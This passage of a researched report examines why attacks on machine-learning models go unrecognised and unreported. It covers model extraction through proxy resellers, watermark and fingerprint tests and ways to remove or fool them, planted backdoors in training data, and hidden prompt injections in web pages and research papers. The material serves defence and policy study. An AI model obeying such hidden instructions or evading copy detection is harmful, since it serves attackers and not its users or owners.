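In many companies, different teams handle model failures and attacks. Machine learning engineers monitor accuracy and retrain models when it falls. Security analysts look for stolen passwords, malware and unusual access to the company's systems. If a fraudster fools a bank's fraud detection model with payments from a normal account, the engineers record a drop in accuracy and the analysts see no intrusion. Neither team records an attack, even though both have done their usual work correctly.

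Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, described this division at 28 organisations. They interviewed the developer in charge of model building and the person responsible for security at each, who in some smaller organisations were the same person. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on models. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. One analyst was much more worried about targeted phishing and malware, and called attacks on models "futuristic". The paper called machine learning systems "illegible" to security analysts, who could not see how they worked. Ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity companies, so businesses in general were probably even less prepared.

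Many of the analysts assumed that popular machine learning software already included protection against attacks. Some organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to handle that protection.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, heard the reverse from several of the 21 data scientists and engineers they interviewed, who believed that security or IT staff were responsible for protecting the models. The researchers recruited participants through a freelancing website without mentioning security, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. None of the 21 monitored their models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy, compared new data with data from a month earlier, or waited for clients to report errors. Methods like these would reveal the bank's fall to 87%, but not the five payments that the backdoor let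 through.

Several data scientists did not know how their colleagues had collected or processed the training data, and one data engineer knew little about the models that would use it. The person who sees a poisoned model fail may therefore know nothing about the data that caused the failure.

The exception was a participant who worked on military data and said of attacks on models, "we see it all the time". This participant was also the only one with colleagues who specialised in machine learning security. Specialists may find attacks that others overlook, but military systems also attract more attackers, and one case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

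The two sets of interviews took place before AI agents became common, and companies may since have brought the teams closer together. There is little later research. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting some of them at a conference in 2023. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, though this doesn't show that anyone exploited them. Professionals with a background in security tended to be concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. With 12 people, one or two different answers could have changed that result. The larger 2022 survey found that people who knew more about machine learning were more concerned about evasion and membership inference, but not about the other attacks.

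Some practitioners do not know which attacks to look for. Appel cites an earlier study in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers named.

### Who recognises an attack

In the Microsoft incidents, people often noticed failures that automated monitors missed. Engineers, customers and others reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how new the generative AI services were, since almost half were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors had also been adapted from tools for other kinds of software.

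A typical monitor measures whether a service responds. One monitor the researchers describe raises an alarm if more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. A language model that follows an injected instruction has not failed in this sense, because it returns an answer on time and without an error message. When the service worked but the answer was wrong, users often had to report the problem. Most of the 38.3% were ordinary malfunctions, but the figure suggests that companies depend heavily on users to notice bad answers, and many attacks on models would also first appear as bad answers.

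Reports from users are harder to handle than automatic alerts because an alert usually identifies the service that failed, while a customer may know only that the answer was strange. At Microsoft, 14.3% of the incidents that people reported had to move between teams, compared with about 9% of those that monitors detected. A complaint about a strange answer may therefore not reach someone who is looking for attacks.

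Sidhu and colleagues add that the effects of some incidents are spread so widely that the companies involved may not be able to detect them. The people affected then have to report the problem, for example by filing a bug report, going to the police or talking to a journalist. But many attacks prompt no complaint. A job seeker who has fooled a screening model has no reason to report it, and a patient whose record an outsider has identified in the training data sees nothing unusual.

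Outside researchers recognised the altered logos on fake login pages as an attack because they knew that a slightly redrawn logo could fool an image model. Someone without that knowledge might have taken the logos for a criminal's careless work. Researchers can make such discoveries only when they can see the evidence, and they rarely have access to a bank's payments or a company's private prompts.

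Attackers sometimes reveal themselves because they want an audience or customers. The users who corrupted Tay did it in public, and the people who tested comments on a spam filter told others what worked. The sellers of ProKYC, the tool for defeating face checks, had to explain what it did in advertisements that investigators could also read. A fraudster with a private backdoor into a bank's model has no such reason to publicize it, and would lose it if the bank found out.

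## Finding out who attacked and why

Investigators of conventional computer crime identify attackers by combining small pieces of technical evidence. An intruder has to control the attack from a server, which has an address and often a domain name. The intruder's software may share code or encryption keys with software from earlier break-ins. Analysts group intrusions that share several such details, then look for a mistake, such as a login from an office network, that connects them to an organisation or a person.

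Krawczyk and colleagues say this work usually covers the attackers, their techniques, the weaknesses they exploit, and "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as malicious addresses and files. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force, is a typical example. It describes the group's techniques and servers, gives indicators that other organisations can search for, and reports that the hackers called both themselves and their tools QTFY.

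Conventional attribution can also fail. Attackers often route their traffic through hijacked devices, and *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) mentions one network, Raptor Train, that infected more than 200,000. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged details pointing to North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Sophistication has also become weaker evidence of a government attack, because lone operators now use AI to run campaigns that once required a skilled team, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

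### What attacks on models leave behind

Many attacks on models give investigators no malware or control server to trace. An altered image, for example, contains only pixel values. In 2023 David Nicholson and Vincent Emanuele tested whether those values reveal how an attacker made the image. They trained a network to distinguish 17 combinations of attack method and settings. It identified the right combination 99.4% of the time when given the exact changes to the image, and about 85% when it had to estimate the changes from the altered image alone. But anyone can download free software that includes these methods, so identifying the method does little to identify the attacker.

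The owner of a poisoned web page may not have written the poison. A reader could have left it in a comment, or an intruder could have added it. A training dataset normally stores the text and perhaps the page's address, but not who wrote each sentence. Wikipedia keeps a history of every edit, but that history may lead only to an account that someone used once.

Extraction leaves more evidence because the attacker needs accounts, payments and a network connection. Attackers conceal these by going through resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so customers there use proxy services known as "transfer stations", which open accounts under false identities, pay with stolen cards and pass on the customers' requests. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and the FBI, adds that some legitimate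 services that offer many models through one connection automatically obscure user information.

Resellers also make grouping attacks by shared infrastructure less reliable. Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who assumed that each set of accounts belonged to one attacker would have blamed one company for queries from all three.

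### The extraction campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic named three Chinese companies in February 2026. In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to American lawmakers, which Lawfare describes. In September it published figures for five companies.

| Disclosed | Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three companies |
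| February | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| February | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | included in the 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
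| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the rows can't be added together. DeepSeek's figure rose about eightyfold between February and September, but Anthropic may have become better at finding DeepSeek's accounts, so the rows don't show how fast extraction grew. The September report also named SenseTime and MiniMax without giving counts. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company.

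Other American developers disclosed less detail. OpenAI told a congressional committee in a February memo that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through disguised third-party services. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused China-based firms. Google's threat researchers described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. They attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any.

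Anthropic named the first three companies mostly on the basis of information attached to the requests. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's queries with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

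A link to a named employee is much stronger evidence than timing. Any customer might switch to a new model on the day of its release, and a reseller could serve several companies with similar plans. But outsiders can't judge the links, because Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. Its September report lists domains and network addresses for a group of deceptive dating apps, so that others can look for them, but has no such list for the extraction campaigns. Publishing one might expose customers' data or help the attackers hide.

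The accused companies have given outsiders little to compare with Anthropic's claims. Newswav's *Chinese AI firms accused of illicitly copying Claude model* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond in February. Alibaba hadn't responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Tian Feng, the expert quoted in that article, said the accusation was meant to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic accused three months later.

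In a dispute over Moonshot's model Kimi K3, a White House adviser accused the company in July of distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train a new model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who objected that the officials had offered no justification and that a model's output isn't copyrighted.

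The dates make it unlikely that Moonshot trained K3 mainly on Fable 5, but they don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers or earlier training on other American models. The copyright objection concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation was common in both countries.

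In September the NSA, CISA and FBI said that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. In a report from the same month, Anthropic wrote that Moonshot had sent its queries overwhelmingly to Opus models, and didn't mention Fable 5 in its account of Moonshot. The agencies may have had other evidence, but they didn't publish it.

Another of the agencies' claims conflicts with a public release date. Their advisory states that DeepSeek distilled several American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among them, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong. This is a reason not to treat every detail of an official attribution as established, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent.

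The advisory names six companies, five of which Anthropic also named. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so both lists may be based on some of the same evidence. Their agreement is therefore less convincing than it would be if the investigations were known to be independent.

### Testing whether one model copies another

A developer that suspects copying can also test the suspected model for it. Researchers have developed several such tests, but Anthropic doesn't report any in its accounts of the campaigns.

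A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in its model's answers. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each new token, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Ordinary text should contain about half of each. The test score is

*z* = (green tokens − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4),

where *T* is the number of tokens. If 130 tokens out of 200 are green, *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Chance would produce a score that high less than once in 50,000 texts.

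A model trained on watermarked answers picks up a weak preference for the tokens the watermark favors. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues detected this preference after fine-tuning, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. If the model had not learned from that text, a result as strong as theirs would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. The method works only if the provider watermarked the answers before the attacker collected them. In 2025 Leyi Pan and colleagues removed inherited watermarks by rewriting the training text or by correcting the copied model's word choices as it wrote.

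A fingerprint relies on unusual behaviour that an independently trained model is unlikely to share. In 2024 a Chinese team recognised its own model in Llama3-V, which students at Stanford had released. The Chinese model could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, which the team had scanned and labelled privately. Llama3-V could read them too and made the same mistakes. Two of the students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

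Other similarities are much weaker evidence. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers, but the web already contained many of them, and a developer could have collected some by accident.

Dataset inference tests whether a model learned from an owner's private training data, either directly or by copying the owner's model. Like membership inference, it relies on a classifier being more certain about the examples it was trained on, so that it takes a larger change to those examples to make it switch its answer. The owner compares the suspected model's certainty about the owner's training examples with its certainty about similar unseen ones. If the model is more certain about the training examples, it may be a copy. Pratyush Maini and colleagues reported in 2021 that 50 examples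 were enough to identify stolen image classifiers with more than 99% confidence.

Sebastian Szyller and colleagues later found that the test could wrongly identify an independently built model as stolen. For example, two companies that photograph the same kinds of road sign may build models that behave similarly, even if they share no photographs. The researchers also got stolen models past the test undetected by training them to be less sensitive to small changes in their inputs, though this made the models somewhat less accurate.

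If investigators have the weights of both the original model and the suspected copy, they can compare them directly. Sally Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairings of 21 open-weight models in 2025 and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. The test detects copies made by taking a model's weights and training them further, but not copies made by distillation, which start from their own random weights and learn only from the original's answers.

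As with alerts about malicious prompts, even a low error rate matters when real cases are rare. If a developer tests 200 rival models and two are copies, a test that catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the others will also flag about two models that aren't copies. With an error rate of 1 in 100,000, a false match would be very unlikely. But these rates only count models that match by chance. A rival developer may have bought watermarked answers from a dealer or unknowingly downloaded them from the public web. The test would then be correct that the model had learned from the original, but an accusation that its developer ran fraudulent accounts would still be false.

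An accuser could also falsely claim that an independently trained model was stolen. In 2024 Jian Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser could do this by choosing altered inputs that fool many models in the same way and presenting them as a fingerprint of the accuser's own model. Such inputs often work on models the accuser has never seen, so the accuser could even register them before the accused model existed. To prevent this, a neutral expert would have to choose or check the inputs.

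Providers may act on suspicion without accusing anyone publicly. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without being told why.

### The many authors of hidden instructions

The motive behind a prompt injection is hard to infer because people with very different aims hide similar text. In March 2023 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used white text on his web page to tell Microsoft's Bing chatbot to include the word "cow" in its output, and it did. The demonstration was harmless, but a thief could use the same technique to make an assistant reveal a user's emails.

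Marketers also use hidden instructions to influence AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft described web pages with "Summarize with AI" buttons that contained hidden instructions for the assistant to remember a company as a trustworthy source. It found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These companies wanted customers, and some may have considered the practice a form of search engine optimisation. Under the definition used here, it is still an attack if they deliberately tried to make the assistant serve them instead of its user.

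An author's explanation is sometimes hard to verify. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers, most of which told AI reviewers to give a favourable review. A Waseda University professor who co-wrote one of the papers defended the text as a measure against "lazy reviewers" who let AI do their work, but someone hoping for a good review could give the same defence. Vishisht Rao and colleagues have proposed that conference organisers, rather than authors, hide instructions in papers so that a review written by a language model contains a telltale phrase.

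An instruction planted on a web page for AI agents can provide some evidence of its purpose. An instruction to send money includes a payment destination that investigators can try to trace. An instruction to visit a web address is more ambiguous, since both a thief and a researcher counting vulnerable agents might record the visits. Investigators can search for the same text elsewhere. They can also ask the owner of the site where it appeared whether they had hired a security tester, though the owner may not know about the text if an intruder or a commenter put it there.

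### Evidence divided between companies

The company that notices an attack often holds too little of the evidence to establish a purpose. Suppose an insurer uses a model to assess photographs of damaged cars, and it starts approving every claim in which a certain blue sticker is visible. Three companies hold parts of the explanation:

- The insurer has the photographs and can show that adding the sticker changes the decision. But models often learn accidental associations.
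- The model's developer has the training data and finds 200 photographs with the sticker, all labelled "approve". They could have come from one honest garage that puts a sticker on every car.
- The company that labelled the photographs has its workers' account records. They show that one worker added all 200 in a single night and changed the labels on 150 of them.

The insurer has a record of a malfunction, the developer has an odd group of photographs, and the labelling company has a record of a worker who was busy one night. These records strongly suggest a planted backdoor only when they are combined. The labelling company has no reason to examine that night's work unless somebody tells it about the sticker.

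A case from Anthropic's September report shows how confusing one company's view of an attack can be. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the answers for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests, through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer uploaded surveillance footage from Chengdu, and Anthropic judged that this person probably had links to the Chinese military. An investigator who identified the author of that request would have found someone who had nothing to do with the extraction.

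Anthropic worked out the arrangement, so an investigation can succeed even when the evidence is divided. But Anthropic has a threat intelligence team and could examine millions of requests. An insurer with one model that behaves strangely has neither such a team nor that much data. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise model providers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare their records because a campaign spread across several of them may look minor to each.

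### When an unproved motive keeps an attack out of the record

An event may never be counted as an attack if nobody can establish its purpose. An honest reporter who doesn't know the attacker's intent has to leave that part of Bieringer and colleagues' proposed form blank, and the event may then be recorded as a malfunction or a breach of the terms of service.

Existing databases also record little about attackers. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, the core fields in the AI Incident Database cover the system, the organisation alleged to have deployed it and the people harmed. Attacker intent appears only in optional classifications, which contributors fill in inconsistently. A search of the database for deliberate attacks will therefore miss any whose intent nobody recorded.

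Failed attribution may not explain why attacks go unreported, because organisations often disclose conventional attacks without knowing who was responsible. A hospital can announce the theft of patient files before anyone has identified the thief. Security companies give unidentified groups temporary labels, such as UNC5807, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, mentions in an advisory on Chinese hackers. Google disclosed the 100,000 prompts sent to Gemini without naming the sender. Anthropic described five cases of suspicious biological research in its September report but deliberately withheld the institutions and countries involved.

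A company can report an attack without knowing who the attacker was. It could report that someone hid instructions on a web page to make its agent send files to an outside address, and other companies could then search for the same text. Reporting an attack without knowing its purpose can be harder. A hospital whose files are stolen knows a crime has occurred because nobody had permission to take them, whatever the thief wanted them for. But a customer who sends a model 3,000 similar questions has permission to ask them. If the provider can't find out how the customer used the answers, it may have nothing to report except heavy use.

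## Why organisations stay silent

A company that has recognised an attack on its model still has to decide whether to tell anyone outside. Where the law doesn't require disclosure, the company can compare the likely consequences of disclosing the attack with those of staying silent. It may also tell a regulator or a customer in confidence, but that doesn't put the attack on the public record, so the comparison below covers only public disclosure.

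### The decision as an inequality

The comparison depends on four quantities:

- *C* is the cost of disclosure, such as lost customers and lawsuits.
- *B* is the benefit of disclosure to the company itself.
- *p* is the chance that the attack becomes known anyway.
- *S* is the extra penalty for having concealed it, such as a fine or angrier customers.

A company that discloses pays *C* − *B*. A company that stays silent pays nothing unless the attack comes out, in which case it pays both *C* and *S* and gets no credit for honesty. Silence therefore costs *p*(*C* + *S*) on average, and disclosure pays if

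*C* − *B* < *p*(*C* + *S*), which is the same as *p* > (*C* − *B*) / (*C* + *S*).

Suppose *C* is $10 million, *B* is $1 million and *S* is $10 million. Disclosure costs $9 million and silence costs an average of $20 million × *p*, so disclosure is cheaper only if *p* exceeds 0.45. If the attack has a 5% chance of coming out, silence costs $1 million on average, and *S*, the penalty for concealment, would have to exceed $170 million for disclosure to be cheaper.

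| Example (in millions of dollars) | *C* | *B* | *S* | Disclosure pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.45 |
| No penalty for concealment | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Large penalty for concealment | 10 | 1 | 35 | 0.20 |
| More damaging attack, same penalty | 50 | 1 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Attack that makes the company look good | 10 | 12 | 10 | any value |

If the penalty stays the same, a more damaging attack raises the threshold because the company has more to lose by disclosing it. But a damaging attack is often harder to hide, so *p* may rise too.

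The model is illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for attacks on machine learning models, and a company deciding whether to disclose can only guess at them. The model also assumes a single decision-maker who cares only about money, although some companies disclose because they think they should. It also leaves out one advantage of silence, since a company can disclose later but can't take a disclosure back.

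### Why attacks on models rarely come out

Conventional data theft often comes to light when the thieves use or share the data. Thieves sell stolen card numbers, the buyers use them, and cardholders complain about payments they didn't make. The American retailer Target confirmed the theft of millions of customers' card details only after customers and card companies revealed it. LinkedIn acknowledged a breach after hackers published 6.5 million encrypted passwords, hoping other hackers would help crack them.

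Many attacks on models leave no victim who would complain and no stolen data for sale. The only people who could reveal such an attack may be a few engineers and the attacker, who does not want to.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about the attack. Suppose each of them independently has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a journalist. If 400 people know, the chance that at least one talks within a year is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. If five engineers know, it is about 0.5%. With the costs in the first row of the table, even a 33% chance of a leak would not make disclosure less expensive than silence.

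For attacks on public chatbots, *p* is much higher, because a screenshot of an outrageous answer can spread within minutes. The public record therefore overrepresents attacks on chatbots and underrepresents attacks on models that work out of sight, such as those that screen payments, insurance claims or job applications.

### What a company loses and who gains

An organisation that discloses an attack may lose customers, particularly if the model is its product. If a supplier announces that an attacker evaded its fraud detector, the banks that buy it may doubt that it works, and rival suppliers can use the announcement to sell their own detectors.

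Disclosure can also help other attackers. A software company can usually fix a flaw before describing it, but retraining a model against one altered image may not protect it against a slightly different one. A public description could therefore remain useful to attackers long after the company has dealt with the original case.

A full account of an attack may expose trade secrets. A provider explaining how it noticed an extraction campaign might have to reveal which payment details and timing patterns it monitors. A developer describing a poisoning attack might have to name the sources of its training data, which would interest competitors and possibly copyright holders.

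Experts disagree about whether reporting AI incidents puts companies at greater risk of lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who said that reporting could open companies to litigation. A representative of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, replied that a well-designed reporting system would reduce the risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. Both could be right, since a report helps a company that followed good practice and hurts one that ignored warnings. Many of the incidents that Grosse and colleagues collected happened because organisations had neglected known good practice. In its main insights from a 2025 meeting on AI incidents, the Future Society (2026) itself says that it is difficult to give companies effective incentives to disclose.

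Fear of lawsuits can also keep a company from making a record for its own use. In a 2023 article based on more than 60 interviews with people who respond to conventional breaches, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, because a court might order the company to hand it over. Without a report, a company that later decides to disclose an attack may be unable to give a reliable account of it.

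Most of the benefits of disclosing an attack go to other organisations. Suppose a bank describes a trick that fooled its fraud model, and 50 other banks each avoid a loss of $1 million. The disclosure saves them $50 million in total, but it costs the first bank $10 million and earns it perhaps $1 million in goodwill. All the banks would be better off if everyone disclosed, yet each does best by staying silent and reading what the others publish. A confidential forum, which participants in the 2022 Georgetown and Stanford workshop found lacking, would reduce the cost of disclosure, but it wouldn't add to the public record unless someone published what was shared there.

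### Share prices after conventional breaches

Researchers use event studies to estimate how much a breach costs shareholders. They calculate how the company's shares would probably have moved without news of the breach and subtract that from the actual movement. If the shares normally follow the market, and they fall 2% on the day of the news while the market falls 0.5%, the estimated effect of the news is a fall of 1.5%.

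Katherine Campbell and colleagues (2003) were the first to apply this method to breaches of computer security. They examined newspaper-reported breaches at American companies and found only limited evidence that shares fell overall. Shares fell significantly only when intruders had gained access to confidential data. Later studies differ in detail, but most find that breaches reduce a company's value. If the 2003 finding also holds for attacks on models, investors may barely react to an evasion attack that exposes no customer data, and companies may overestimate *C*. The reaction might be larger for a company whose main product is a model.

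Such studies are limited because they mostly measure attacks that companies chose to disclose. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne also collected attacks that companies had hidden until outsiders discovered them. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives their results, based on data from 2010 to 2015 on attacks against American listed companies.

| Attacks | Average fall in share value over three days | Over one month |
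|---|---|---|
| Disclosed promptly by the company | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Hidden, then discovered by outsiders | 1.5% | 3.56% |

For a company worth $10 billion, the one-month falls come to $72 million and $356 million.

Investors may have punished the companies for concealment, or the hidden attacks may have been worse to begin with. The three researchers found evidence for the second explanation. The hidden attacks were more severe than the disclosed ones, both by the companies' own damage estimates and by an index based on the type of data, the number of stolen records and the source of the breach. This fits the model, in which a damaging attack raises the threshold for disclosure.

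The figures also allow a rough estimate of that threshold. If the hidden and disclosed attacks had been equally severe, *C* would be 0.72% of the company's value and *C* + *S* would be 3.56%. Ignoring *B*, disclosure would cost less than staying silent, on average, if *p* exceeded 0.72/3.56, or about 0.20. Because the hidden attacks were worse, disclosing them would have cost more than 0.72%, so the real threshold for those companies was higher.

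Amir, Levi and Livne estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened, and keep quiet when investors suspect less. This threshold measures what investors believe now, whereas *p* is the chance that they find out later, so its closeness to 0.45 in the invented example is a coincidence. The reasoning is similar, though. If investors already suspect an attack, the share price has probably fallen somewhat, so the company loses less by confirming it. When nobody outside the company has noticed an attack on a model, investors have no particular reason to suspect one.

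The sample can't include attacks that never became public. Those may have been milder than the ones that outsiders discovered, or just better hidden. Listed companies disclosed about 300 attacks in the period, while Verizon counted more than 20,000 data breaches in the American private sector. Verizon's figure also covers unlisted companies, so the ratio isn't a disclosure rate.

The study's evidence on lawsuits is mixed. According to its summary, companies usually say that the attack was too minor to report, but the real reason for their silence is probably litigation, which follows disclosure almost automatically. Yet companies in high-tech industries, which the researchers treated as having a high litigation risk, were more likely to disclose. Shareholders can also sue over concealment, so the threat of lawsuits raises *S* as well as *C*. The silent companies also had weaker governance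 and fewer financial analysts following them. Many AI start-ups are unlisted and have hardly any analysts following them, so they may not behave like listed high-tech companies.

The people who make the decision may have personal reasons for silence. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading by managers at companies that withheld news of an attack. Managers traded less where state law clearly required disclosure than where it left more to their judgement. A manager who can sell shares before the news comes out gains from a delay that harms the other shareholders. The inequality leaves out this conflict of interest because it treats the company as one decision-maker.

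### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that April and informed the board. They decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

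The New York Times revealed the intrusion on 4 July 2024, nearly 15 months after the staff meeting. OpenAI hadn't told the police or the FBI either, and Fortune (2024) reports that the company did not think the hacker was linked to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, took the problem more seriously and argued in a memo to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

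This was a conventional break-in. The intruder read employees' discussions but did not get the source code of OpenAI's systems (Paganini, 2024, *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach*). However, the executives' reason for silence, that no customer's or partner's data was stolen, would also justify not disclosing most attacks on models. A competitor can extract a model's abilities, or an intruder can plant a backdoor in it, without taking any such data.

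The case also shows that a large organisation can keep a secret for a long time. Anyone at the April meeting could have told a journalist, but the story took more than a year to come out. An attack on a model would probably have stayed hidden for longer if only a few engineers had discussed it.

### The 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, the public learned of an intrusion at Anthropic from the researchers at Cathedral who had carried it out. Cathedral is a security start-up founded a few months earlier by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Anthropic invites outsiders to test its systems and report what they find, and Cathedral tested them with AI agents. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. According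 to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. The researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, or the model's source code or weights. Anthropic also found no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) adds the company's claim that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

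凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the Washington Post's reporting, says Anthropic acknowledged that the systems held business contacts for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic had notified federal officials. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences, breaking some rules of the testing programme and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral answered that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. In its draft report, Cathedral called the findings a wake-up call for American companies.

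Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Washington Post's invitation and judged that the researchers had found a significant problem. Many companies struggle to control the outside software connected to their systems, but Stamos thought Anthropic could have done better.

Each side had an interest in its own version. Anthropic wanted the intrusion to look small. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so a successful intrusion at a leading AI company is good advertising for it. Tangermann reports that investors had valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies were paying for its services. Neither company has published enough to settle the disagreement, and nobody has named the suppliers of the faulty software.

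The intruders wanted publicity, so Anthropic could hardly have kept this intrusion secret, and *p* in the inequality was close to 1. Spies who entered through the same software would have wanted secrecy, and the public would have depended on Anthropic to detect and announce the intrusion.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must describe their important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after.

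Two language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples. The researchers then looked at whether each company had mentioned that type of risk before the incident, and whether it afterwards mentioned the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident in a separate notice.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
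|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

A company can mention a type of risk without reporting any event, so the 44.5% is less reassuring than it may look. For example, Meta's annual report of January 2026 warned that "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" might occur. A reader couldn't tell from that sentence whether, or how often, anyone had attacked Meta's agents.

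Reports of actual events were much rarer. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and that only 1% of incidents led to a filing change that mentioned the incident. They also cite Chincholikar and Chawla, who found that companies rarely mention specific incidents in SEC filings made after AI incidents.

Most of the 1,901 incidents are not attacks, because the databases also cover discrimination, misinformation and ordinary malfunctions. Allmendinger and colleagues put attacks in a category with errors and breakdowns. Filings covered the type of risk for 67% of the incidents in that category, compared with 2% for damage to society, such as harm to the news media or to democratic processes. Companies are therefore more willing to warn about attacks and malfunctions than about most other AI risks, probably because attacks and malfunctions also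 threaten the company's money.

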